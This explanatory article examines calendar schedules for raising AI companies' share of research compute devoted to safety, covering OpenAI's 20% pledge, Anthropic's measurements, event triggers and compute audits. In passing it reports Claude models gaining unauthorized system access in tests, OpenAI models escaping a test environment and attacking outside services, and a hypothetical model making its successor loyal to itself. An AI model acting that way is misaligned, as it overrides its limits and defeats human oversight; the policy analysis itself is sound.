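# Fixed calendar schedules for raising the safety share of automated AI research

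## Why the safety share would need a schedule

A calendar schedule for AI safety research is an AI company's commitment to devote stated fractions of its research to safety from stated dates, whatever its AI systems can do by then. The leading AI companies expect AI systems to take over much of AI research, and they say that when this happens they will direct a good part of the new labor to making AI safe. The fraction of a company's research labor or computing power that goes to safety is its safety share. A promise to raise this share someday is easy to make and to put off, which is why there is interest in tying it to a definite date or event, such as a worrying test result.

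### Research that AI systems do

Automated research is AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. The term also covers the computing power their experiments use. A model may write the code for an experiment, run it, read the results and choose what to try next. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes handing a growing part of its own development work to AI. That trend could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

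In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which grades the company's research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means roughly that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for the grading. One set of Claude models studied how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so the exact level deserves some caution.

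Labor is only half of research. Someone has to have the idea and write the code, and then a great many chips have to run the test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Under this formula, ten times the labor with the same computing power yields only about 3.5 times the progress. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. That share drops below half once Tadepalli accounts for the extra computing power the company would have bought to keep its faster researchers busy. Nobody has shown that the same exponents hold for safety research. But if similar exponents do, a company that assigned many AI researchers to safety and gave them few chips would get much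 less safety research than you would expect from the headcount.

### The plan to redirect AI labor

The public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a larger part in safety work as the systems improve, according to Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024 and has since joined METR. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her for the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, said more bluntly that once AI becomes really dangerous, the companies will use it to figure out how to make AI safe. He admitted that this sounds circular.

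Cotra calls the period in which the plan would have to work "crunch time". It starts when AI automates AI research and ends when superintelligence too powerful to control arrives. She thinks it could last a year or less, though in conversation she also allowed for two years or six. During that time, people would have to move enormous amounts of AI labor from capabilities research (making AI systems more able) to protective work. Her list of protective work includes alignment research (getting AI systems to want what their makers intend), defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, changes to political institutions, and better collective decision-making. Companies now count only part of this work in their safety share.

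She defends the basic idea by pointing to older technologies. Cars made carjackings and drive-by shootings possible, but police use cars too. Computers enabled both hacking and the automated tools that detect it. Early research-automating systems could likewise help people control and align the next generation of systems, which could help with the generation after that. She worries about how narrow the window for this is and about whether the systems can be trusted. Checking everything the AI researchers produce slows the work down, but if people stop checking, they may be handing power to systems that would misuse it.

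Others doubt that there will be enough time, however the labor is divided. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI. The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, reads Anthropic's conduct as a plan to race to the most capable AI that it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead over competitors for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, a company that waits for the pause before raising its safety share will get only a few weeks of concentrated safety work, which makes the case for raising the share earlier much stronger.

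The companies might also not follow through. Wiblin observes that they call the redirection of resources their strategy, yet none had stated what fraction of its AI labor it would redirect during crunch time. He adds that competitive pressure at that moment could be irresistible. A schedule addresses this worry but does little for the others, because it cannot make an untrustworthy AI researcher trustworthy or extend the time available.

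No company seems to have stated a fraction since the interview. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% predates the interview and covered computing power that the company had already secured, not the labor of future AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no number. Lifland used the word "nebulous" on December 1, 2026.

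### How much goes to safety now

Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026 went to safety research. Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to 凤凰网, it is safety's share of the computing used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing. The Chinese report is more detailed and appeared within a day of Anthropic's post, so its reading is probably the better one. If so, safety's share of automated research was about twice its share of Anthropic's research overall, which is mildly encouraging for the plan.

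Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because it leaves out work that improves both capabilities and safety, as well as the computing power that runs its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. It also notes that safety research often needs far less computing power than training a leading model, so 6% of the computing power may represent more than 6% of the effort. That is a fair point about human researchers, but it weakens as AI systems take over the work, because an AI system's labor is itself computing power.

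The estimate covers one week at one company, which did the counting itself. Still, computing power is a sensible thing to count. Anthropic regards it as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). The company discussed reserving computing power for safety work as one possible use of such tracking. This is close to the idea of a safety share, but the company didn't set a level or a date.

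Financial documents are less help. The prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 share offering breaks down the company's computing power but does not separate safety from capabilities, so no one can work out a safety share from it. Financial figures do show how large the sums are. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, one percentage point of the total is close to $400 million a year, almost as much as the entire 2023 figure.

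A percentage also needs a base, the total it is a percentage of. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies regularly publish how they use their computing power. In their invented example of such a disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of all computing power and other research takes 4%, while the rest serves customers, screens for misuse or sits idle. The company could honestly report the share for other research as 4% of all computing power or as about 6% of research computing.

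### Discretion, event trigger, calendar schedule

A company that intends to raise its safety share can leave the timing to its managers, tie the increase to something observable, or fix the dates in advance.

Under management discretion, which is how things work today, a company's leaders raise or lower the safety share when they judge it right. This lets them act quickly and respond to facts that no rule-writer foresaw. In November 2026 Anthropic moved staff from capabilities teams to safety and security work, at about the time it delayed the training of its next model. It is unclear how many people moved; a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) described them only as "a significant number of researchers". Another commenter there asked how outsiders could tell the training delay from a natural gap between training runs. The same question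 arises for any discretionary move, because there is no prior commitment to compare it with.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the engineers joined the security, reliability and privacy teams, that the company also assigned researchers who train new models to safeguards and security, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could go back. Anthropic described its changes at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The shift was substantial but temporary by design, and because the 150 engineers came from product work, moving them did not by itself take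 anyone away from capabilities research. The number of people moved to safety can therefore rise while the balance between safety and capabilities research hardly changes.

An event trigger is a rule that raises the safety share when somebody observes a specified result or event, such as a test score, a risk estimate or an accident. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a rule of this type in 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to prepare for deliberately pacing automated research. Analysts would first identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company's work passed a threshold, policy would give it an incentive to move resources out of those activities. The company could move them into research that makes further automation safer, whether by improving the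 models or by making society more resilient, or into serving customers and building new applications.

A company could comply fully with the IFP scheme and leave its safety share unchanged by selling the freed computing power to customers. IFP also leaves the thresholds for later work. It favors the if-then form because people who disagree about whether automated research will ever become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does, and those who expect no danger expect to give up nothing. It also asks, but doesn't answer, how much time policymakers would have to decide if capabilities keep growing exponentially.

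A company can also drop a trigger before it fires. Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to stop training a model at a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this commitment with more flexible responses. One executive's reason was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In effect, the company moved from an event trigger back toward discretion under the kind of pressure that Wiblin expects to be worst in crunch time. A company can repeal a calendar schedule just as easily if no outsider can enforce it.

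Under a calendar schedule, the company commits to reaching stated safety shares on stated dates, whatever has happened by then. In a hypothetical example, it would devote 10% of its research computing to safety from January 2027, 20% from July 2027 and 40% from January 2028. The July increase would not depend on test results or on anyone agreeing that AI had become dangerous. But the share would also stay at 10% until July even if AI became dangerous in March.

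Fully dated schedules are rare, so the case for them has to rest on partial examples, models and analogies from other fields. Cotra wants AI companies to publish their highest internal test scores every three months instead of whenever they release a product, because a company can use a dangerous model internally long before the public sees it. Her proposal would schedule reporting but not the allocation of resources. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, comes somewhat closer. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a target date of January 1, 2027 for developing an internal method that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outside participants in its reward program combined. It finished in October, almost three months early.

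That goal was a promise about a result, with a date but no resource share. Anthropic said it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, since research is hard to predict. A safety share is easier to promise in one respect, because a company has more control over where its computing power goes than over what its researchers discover. It is also a weaker promise, since a company could devote 40% of its research computing to safety and find nothing that works.

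## The parts of a dated commitment

Suppose a company adopted the invented schedule of 10%, 20% and 40%, and an outsider wanted to check in August 2027 whether it was complying. The outsider would know that 20% of research computing was due, but would also need to know the period over which to measure it, whether the share should jump or climb between dates, whose work counts, and who may change the numbers. A vaguer promise might also omit the base, or the unit, which could be staff, AI labor, computing power or money. If any of these details is missing, the company can usually interpret the promise in a way that it has kept. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had a number, a base and a period, and people still disagreed about what it required.

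### OpenAI's 20%

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and then run it on vast amounts of computing power, an early form of the plan that the leading companies now share. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

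"Secured to date" limits the base to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, however much it acquired later. People soon left out those words and so described a larger promise than OpenAI had made. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post also omitted "to date", so its readers could think the pledge covered whatever OpenAI secured over the following four years. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked whether the company would honor its commitment of 20 percent "of its computing resources".

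Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to even the smaller amount, 20% of the July 2023 stock. Its computing power came out of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned the team down. One source said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year.

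Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned. Another said that the shortage had been there from the start. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, Leike resigned, and the company disbanded the team after ten months, reassigning its members, who numbered about 25. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

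When OpenAI answered the senators in the summer of 2024, it said it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period" and continued to uphold that commitment. It also said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for superintelligence alignment, and it had described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on misuse and bias. The later term "AI safety" covers all of this work, so computing power spent making ChatGPT safer could count toward a pledge made for superintelligence alignment.

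The four years in OpenAI's promise run until July 2027. If the promise allows most of the computing power to come in the fourth year, nobody could have shown in May 2024 that OpenAI had broken it, even though the team at the center of the promise no longer existed.

### A fixed stock in a growing fleet

The readings differ so much because "compute" can mean a set of chips or an amount of chip time. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips for four years, safety research would get a fifth of the 2023 capacity each year. If it instead spread a fifth of one year's chip time over four years, safety research would get a quarter as much each year.

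An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the 2023 stock is 100 units, where a unit is an amount of capacity that can run all year, and the company's whole fleet of chips doubles annually. The percentages in the table are shares of that year's fleet.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the whole fleet | 100 units | 200 units | 400 units | 800 units | – |
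| 5 units a year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 20 units |
| 2 units a year, then 14 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.75% | 20 units |
| 20 units a year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 units |
| 20% of the current fleet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 units |

The senators' wording suggests the bottom row, which totals fifteen times as much as the least generous readings. Under the most generous reading of OpenAI's own wording, which is 20 units every year, safety's share of the fleet still falls from 20% to 2.5%. If 20 units in total are enough, the company could do nothing for three years and then meet the whole pledge with 2.5% of its fleet in the fourth.

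Doubling every year is not an extreme assumption. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017 (Quartz, 2026), which means its spending would more than double each year on average. If a fleet grew as fast as Anthropic's spending on computing, about fourfold a year, 20 units a year would fall from 20% of the fleet to about 0.3% by the fourth year.

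A percentage of the current fleet grows with the fleet. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modeled how an AI company might divide its computing power. In that model, a constant 5% safety share provides twice as much computing power after six months because the fleet has doubled. A fixed amount does have advantages. The company already has the chips and can say exactly what it is giving up, and the amount would stay the same if the company's fortunes fell and its fleet shrank. But a company that wants safety research to keep up with the rest of its work needs to commit a percentage of whatever computing power it is using at the time.

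### Choosing the unit and the base

Staff is the easiest unit to count, but a headcount can mislead. OpenAI could truthfully have reported that its Superalignment team had about 25 people while refusing them the chips for their more ambitious ideas. Money covers both salaries and chips. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. But a dollar buys more computing each year, so equal budgets in different years do not buy equal amounts of research. AI labor is closest to what companies say they will redirect, but it is the hardest of the four units to count because a thousand copies of a small model may do less than ten copies of a large one.

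Computing power avoids some of this, but it still needs a common measure. Dean and Larsen would have each company log every workload in GPU-hours, the hours it uses an AI chip. Their sample log contains four types of chip, and they weight the hours before adding them up because an hour on an old chip is worth much less than an hour on a new one. Without the weights, a company could give safety researchers its oldest chips and report the same share as if it had given them the newest.

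What the total includes also matters. A company may rent most of its chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing power a developer uses from what it owns. "Secured" computing power is a vaguer category than either. OpenAI explains in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that securing computing power takes commitments made years in advance. Its announcement does not make clear whether the 2023 base includes a contract signed in June 2023 for chips arriving in 2025. Usage over the past quarter is a better base because an auditor can check it against logs.

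The same percentage can describe different things. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring of its riskiest work added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the monitoring covered a quarter of the company's computing, it would add 5% to the total. None of that extra computing may be research, because monitoring AI agents can improve safety without discovering anything. A company that had promised "20% for safety" might be tempted to count it, so the drafters have to say whether monitoring belongs in the share. Telling safety research from capabilities research is even harder. Amodei's "substantial fraction" is the vaguest wording, since no evidence could contradict it.

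### Between the dates

A commitment that sets only a total and a final date lets the company deliver nearly all of the computing power at the end. In Gan's model, this is a poor use of it even if the company delivers the full total, because safety research builds knowledge that lowers all later risk, and knowledge gained earlier lowers risk for longer. When the computing power is diverted from customers, the best schedule in the model generally gives safety more relative to customers early on than later.

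Intermediate dates help, but the required share can still rise between them in steps or along a ramp. With steps, the company in the opening example would have to give a fifth of its research computing to safety teams on January 1, 2028, whether or not they had experiments ready to run. A ramp starting in July would raise the share by a little over three percentage points a month. That would be easier for the researchers but harder for the auditor, who would have to detect small changes in a number that may fluctuate from week to week. A one-week estimate like Anthropic's would depend on whether the company was finishing a large training run or between runs. A quarterly average would work well for steps. For a ramp, the auditor would have to compare it with the average share required over the quarter, because the requirement keeps rising.

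### Who is bound, and who can change the terms

OpenAI disagreed with Kahn's sources about whom the 20% was for, so a schedule has to specify whose research counts and which company must provide for it. It also has to address subsidiaries and outside groups that receive donated computing power.

A company may not want to commit to a schedule unless its rivals do too. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' commitments, suggests that when a measure would be costly and ineffective if one company adopted it alone, the company should promise to adopt it once assured that all the other leading companies will. The company should also explain what assurance it would accept. Otherwise the promise commits it to almost nothing, because it can always call the assurance insufficient. Even with that explanation, the promise is an event trigger rather than a dated commitment, because the safety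 share rises when the last rival signs.

Kahn's account suggests that OpenAI never had to announce a change to the pledge's terms. The pledge covered four years, but each budget covered only three months, and the people who set the budget were free to give the team less. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing inside the company to argue successfully for the team's allocation. After he left, the team had nobody to argue for it and no rule to cite. A schedule would have needed priority over the quarterly budget, and a named body, preferably not the executives competing for the same chips, to approve and publish any exception. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor figures such as its allocation of computing power. They could report a missed date, but that would not give them the power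 to enforce it.

### A safety minimum, with and without dates

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government require leading AI companies to use at least about 5% of their computing power for safety research, or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. They would publish the results and, with approved exceptions, the code. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more, and the auditors would see the full records. The government would adjust these rules until the work seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress, then raise the minimum to about 25%.

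The safety share is measured against all computing power, including what serves customers. If research used two thirds of Anthropic's total, safety's 6% share of research computing would be 4% of the total, slightly below the proposed starting point. So the first stage might require little more than a company already does, apart from the duty to publish.

The second stage is a much larger change, partly because the AI Futures Project pairs it with a requirement that 70% of computing power serve outside customers. That leaves 5% for capabilities research. Without the customer requirement, the same 25% could leave capabilities research untouched. Gan's model starts with 50% of computing power in capabilities research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. The company could then reach 25% in several ways:

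| Where the computing power comes from | Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Safety as a share of research computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Capabilities research | 30% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 5% | 25% | 70% | 83% |

Computing power for extra safety work can come from customers or from capabilities research. Gan finds that which source loses customers less service depends on how much of the computing power freed when capabilities research ends could go to them. If they could use all of it at once, then in his baseline the extra safety work should take computing power from customers for now, because slowing research would delay that gain. If they could use none of it, taking from research loses them less service. A schedule that sets only safety's percentage of all computing power leaves this choice to the company, which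 will probably protect whichever use it values more.

The AI Futures Project gives no date for the move from 5% to 25%. Adding one might produce the following, with invented dates:

| Part | As proposed | As a calendar schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | None; the increase comes once the rules work | January 1, 2027 and January 1, 2028 |
| Share | About 5%, then about 25% | 5%, then 25% |
| Unit and base | All of a company's computing power | The same, averaged over each quarter |
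| Path | Adjustment of the rules, then an increase | A single step |
| Who is bound | Leading US AI companies | The same companies, listed by name |
| Who may change it | The government, guided by measurements of AI capabilities | The government, by a published amendment made before the date |

The date removes the need to declare the trial a success. Under the original proposal, officials have to judge how much safety progress is enough and how much capabilities progress is too much. They have no deadline, and the minimum stays at 5% until they decide, so a company that preferred 5% would only have to prolong the debate. With a date, the minimum rises unless the government acts to stop it. Companies would also know a year ahead how much computing power they had to free, which matters because they sign chip contracts so far in advance.

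The AI Futures Project chose 5% for the trial because that was low enough to be fine even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. At 25%, five times as much computing power would be at stake if the rules did not work. Publication gives some protection, since a company that used this computing power for capabilities research would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But when the AI Futures Project modeled the 25% minimum, it still assumed that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of computing power directly on capabilities research. Only 5% was officially left for that research, so this doubled the effective amount.

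Gan compared constant shares fixed in advance with shares chosen after learning how safety research works, and found that committing early made outcomes only slightly worse in the cases he tested. The exception was safety work that also advances capabilities, the same problem the AI Futures Project's trial would look for. On this evidence, uncertainty about how much safety research will speed up capabilities is a better reason to avoid setting a date than uncertainty about how productive the research will be, which is a weak reason.

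The dated version is also no longer tied to what AI can do. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the point where AI fully automates software engineering, for which its members' median forecasts run from 2027 to 2030. January 2028 might come well before that point or after it. But the group also has doubts about waiting for the milestone, because the government might change its mind, or even more dangerous milestones might pass before people agreed that this one had. It recommends starting a pilot minimum of 5% to 20% immediately, so the first date in the schedule does almost no harm to its plan. The second date is riskier, because the minimum would rise to 25% on January 1, 2028 even if the auditors were still arguing over which code the companies could keep secret.

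## What a date settles and what must still be measured

The main argument for a calendar schedule is that a date, such as January 1, 2028, starts the obligation to raise the safety share without a test. An event trigger needs something to measure, a threshold, an assessor, and agreement that AI has crossed the threshold, and a company that would rather not raise its share can dispute any of these. After the date, somebody must still check compliance by finding out where the company's computing power is going and whether the work it supports is really safety research.

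### What an event trigger needs

In late 2026 the leading companies were still arguing over what to measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss falls as its predictions improve. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Converted to perplexity, these losses are equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 and 2.1 equally likely continuations, respectively.

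In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and described several drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Each company tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at Anthropic may not mean the same thing at OpenAI. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring answers. A trigger based on loss would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o1, two OpenAI models that have almost the same loss (about 0.904) but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Companies limited only in pretraining might also do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

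Broader measures can disagree too. In August 2026, IFP reported that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup. Anthropic's results would have triggered a rule that raised the safety share when progress accelerated, but Epoch AI's would not.

Someone also has to choose the threshold, and may later change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covering August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report. An updated threshold may well be better, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has improved it or just made it harder for its own models to reach. A company can also change a date, but everyone can see whether the new one is earlier or later.

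Risk thresholds are even harder to apply. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit of roughly 1% per company per month on the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment. If three companies each ran that risk for eighteen months, and the monthly risks were independent, the total risk would be about 42%. At 2% a month, it would be about 66%. An assessor would therefore have to distinguish 1% from 2%, but the METR report that the group cited as an existing example of outside assessment contained no numerical risk estimates.

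METR's next major assessment shows that an assessor's job is hard even with good access. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That commercial reason is understandable, but the redactions leave the public unable to check METR's conclusions.

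Publishing everything would not have ended the argument either, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. If a company had promised to raise its safety share once AI caused most of the acceleration in its research, the increase would already have been due by METR's figure of 80%, but not by Tadepalli's recalculation, which came out below half.

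Assessors may also come under political pressure. The AI Futures Project worries that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. It thinks favoritism would be easier to catch under a uniform rule about computing power. A single date for all companies has the same advantage, since an exemption for one would be hard to hide.

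### Agreement that comes too late

People may also agree too late that a milestone has been reached. The AI Futures Project wants aggressive pacing to begin at a milestone it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. No company is likely to test this, so people would have to infer it from productivity figures and what executives say. The group's fear that worse milestones could pass before people agree on this one is therefore quite plausible.

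In one worked example, AI goes from Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in a year and a half. A nine-month dispute over whether the first milestone had been reached would take up half of that time. An event trigger would leave the safety share unchanged during the dispute, while a calendar schedule would still raise it.

This argument is strong against triggers based on a gradual change in ability, but weaker against triggers based on incidents. In July 2026, as IFP recounts, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That break-in was a definite event, unlike AI's ability to replace a software engineer, which is a matter of degree. A company could agree in advance to raise its safety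 share within weeks of such an event, although the increase would come only after something had gone wrong.

### Time to prepare

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes a scheme in which a company must halt development unless it can persuade outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover expects that if companies promise only to pause when the situation becomes dangerous, the pause will come as a surprise, because nobody has set a date for it. Governments might then have too little time to coordinate. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects.

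Westover is writing about a halt to development. Raising the safety share from 20% to 40% is much milder, but it still takes preparation. The company has to free the chips, the safety teams need experiments worth running on them, and the auditors need staff and access. All of them can start work a year before a known date. They can also prepare for an event trigger, but it is harder to justify hiring auditors for a test result that may be three years away. A fixed date also makes coordination easier, since a government can ask another country's companies to match an increase due in January 2028. It has less to offer if it can only promise that its own companies will act once a test produces a certain result.

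The same argument counts against distant dates. Westover wants restrictions now, partly because a promise to stop later is hard to believe and a company can show it is serious by giving up something significant today. A promise to raise the safety share in 2029 has much the same problem as a promise to raise it when AI becomes dangerous. A schedule is more believable if its first step comes soon and requires a real sacrifice. Because everybody gets the warning, companies also have time to do restricted work early or press for a postponement.

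### The information a date ignores

An obvious objection is that a date avoids the measurement problem only by ignoring what we could have learned from measuring. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls a restriction unconditional if it applies whatever happens, such as a 10% cap on the computing power used for AI research. Conditional pacing depends on something like a risk assessment. Lifland treats the distinction as a spectrum, with rules in the middle that officials adjust as they learn more. A calendar schedule is near the unconditional end because, although it can become stricter over time, the changes don't depend on new information.

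The AI Futures Project accepts much of this reply. It thinks holding capabilities research to a constant percentage of computing power would work less well than a good system of risk assessment, because most of the time gained would come while AI was still relatively weak. Time gained later would be worth more, since the risks would be greater and the AI systems could do more useful safety work. A rising schedule helps with this only if its larger steps happen to come when they are needed.

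Some findings also call for a response other than changing the safety share. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people. The AI Futures Project says the company should stop using that model and wait until it has good safeguards. Doubling the safety share would be a poor substitute, and could make matters worse if the same model did the extra safety research.

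How much is lost by using a fixed date depends on how good the information it ignores would have been. The AI Futures Project is comparing a fixed percentage with risk assessment done well, and Westover doubts that anyone can do it well yet. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgments without settled principles and under heavy pressure to let development continue, which Westover thinks would probably lead them to approve dangerous models. If Westover is right, using a date now ignores fairly little information that a rule based on risk assessment could have used. It would ignore more once METR and its successors could produce estimates that both sides accepted.

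A company with a schedule can also raise its safety share early, for example if tests in March look alarming and the next increase isn't due until July. But its managers would have to decide to do so, and the schedule was supposed to improve on relying on their decisions.

### Checking the share

Setting a date instead of waiting for an event removes the need to establish that the event has happened, but someone must still check that the safety share has risen. For this, Lifland recommends verified compute disclosure, in which companies regularly report how they use their computing power and outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on AI research short of switching off the chips would need something like it. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) supports measuring computing power, listing its amount and allocation among the things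 that can be verified now or in the near future.

In the disclosure process Dean and Larsen describe, the company first logs every workload on its chips. An entry for a research job records the hours used, the type of chip, the owner, and the code and data. It also records which AI agent started the job, and which further jobs and agents the job started. These links matter for automated research because without them an auditor might be unable to tell which project thousands of small jobs belonged to. For customers who do not allow the company to keep their data, the log contains no transcripts, so the auditor has less evidence.

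The company then weights the hours by type of chip. If half its chips were old and half new, and each new chip did the work of four old ones, safety teams given all the old chips would have half the chips but only 20% of the computing power.

Next, AI systems and people classify the workloads. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, capabilities research takes 64%, other research 4%, serving customers 19%, and misuse classifiers 4%, while 7% sits idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also produces data that the company uses for training, so Dean and Larsen add it to capabilities research, bringing that category to 66%.

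The 4% for other research covers all research that does little for capabilities, which could include some work on products, so it may not all be safety research. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to support a ceiling on capabilities research, which only requires separating capabilities research from everything else. A safety schedule sets a minimum for safety research, so the company also has to separate safety research from the rest of the 4%.

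After classifying the workloads, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 of its non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If a tenth of that computing power actually went to capabilities research, about 96% of such samples would contain at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% did, about 45% of single samples would contain one, rising to about 91% over four disclosures. Someone would still have to recognize from the company's description that the project was mislabelled.

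Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework required by SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and then moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect this to prompt a good deal of internal checking, because the chief executive and board will want to be sure they aren't lying.

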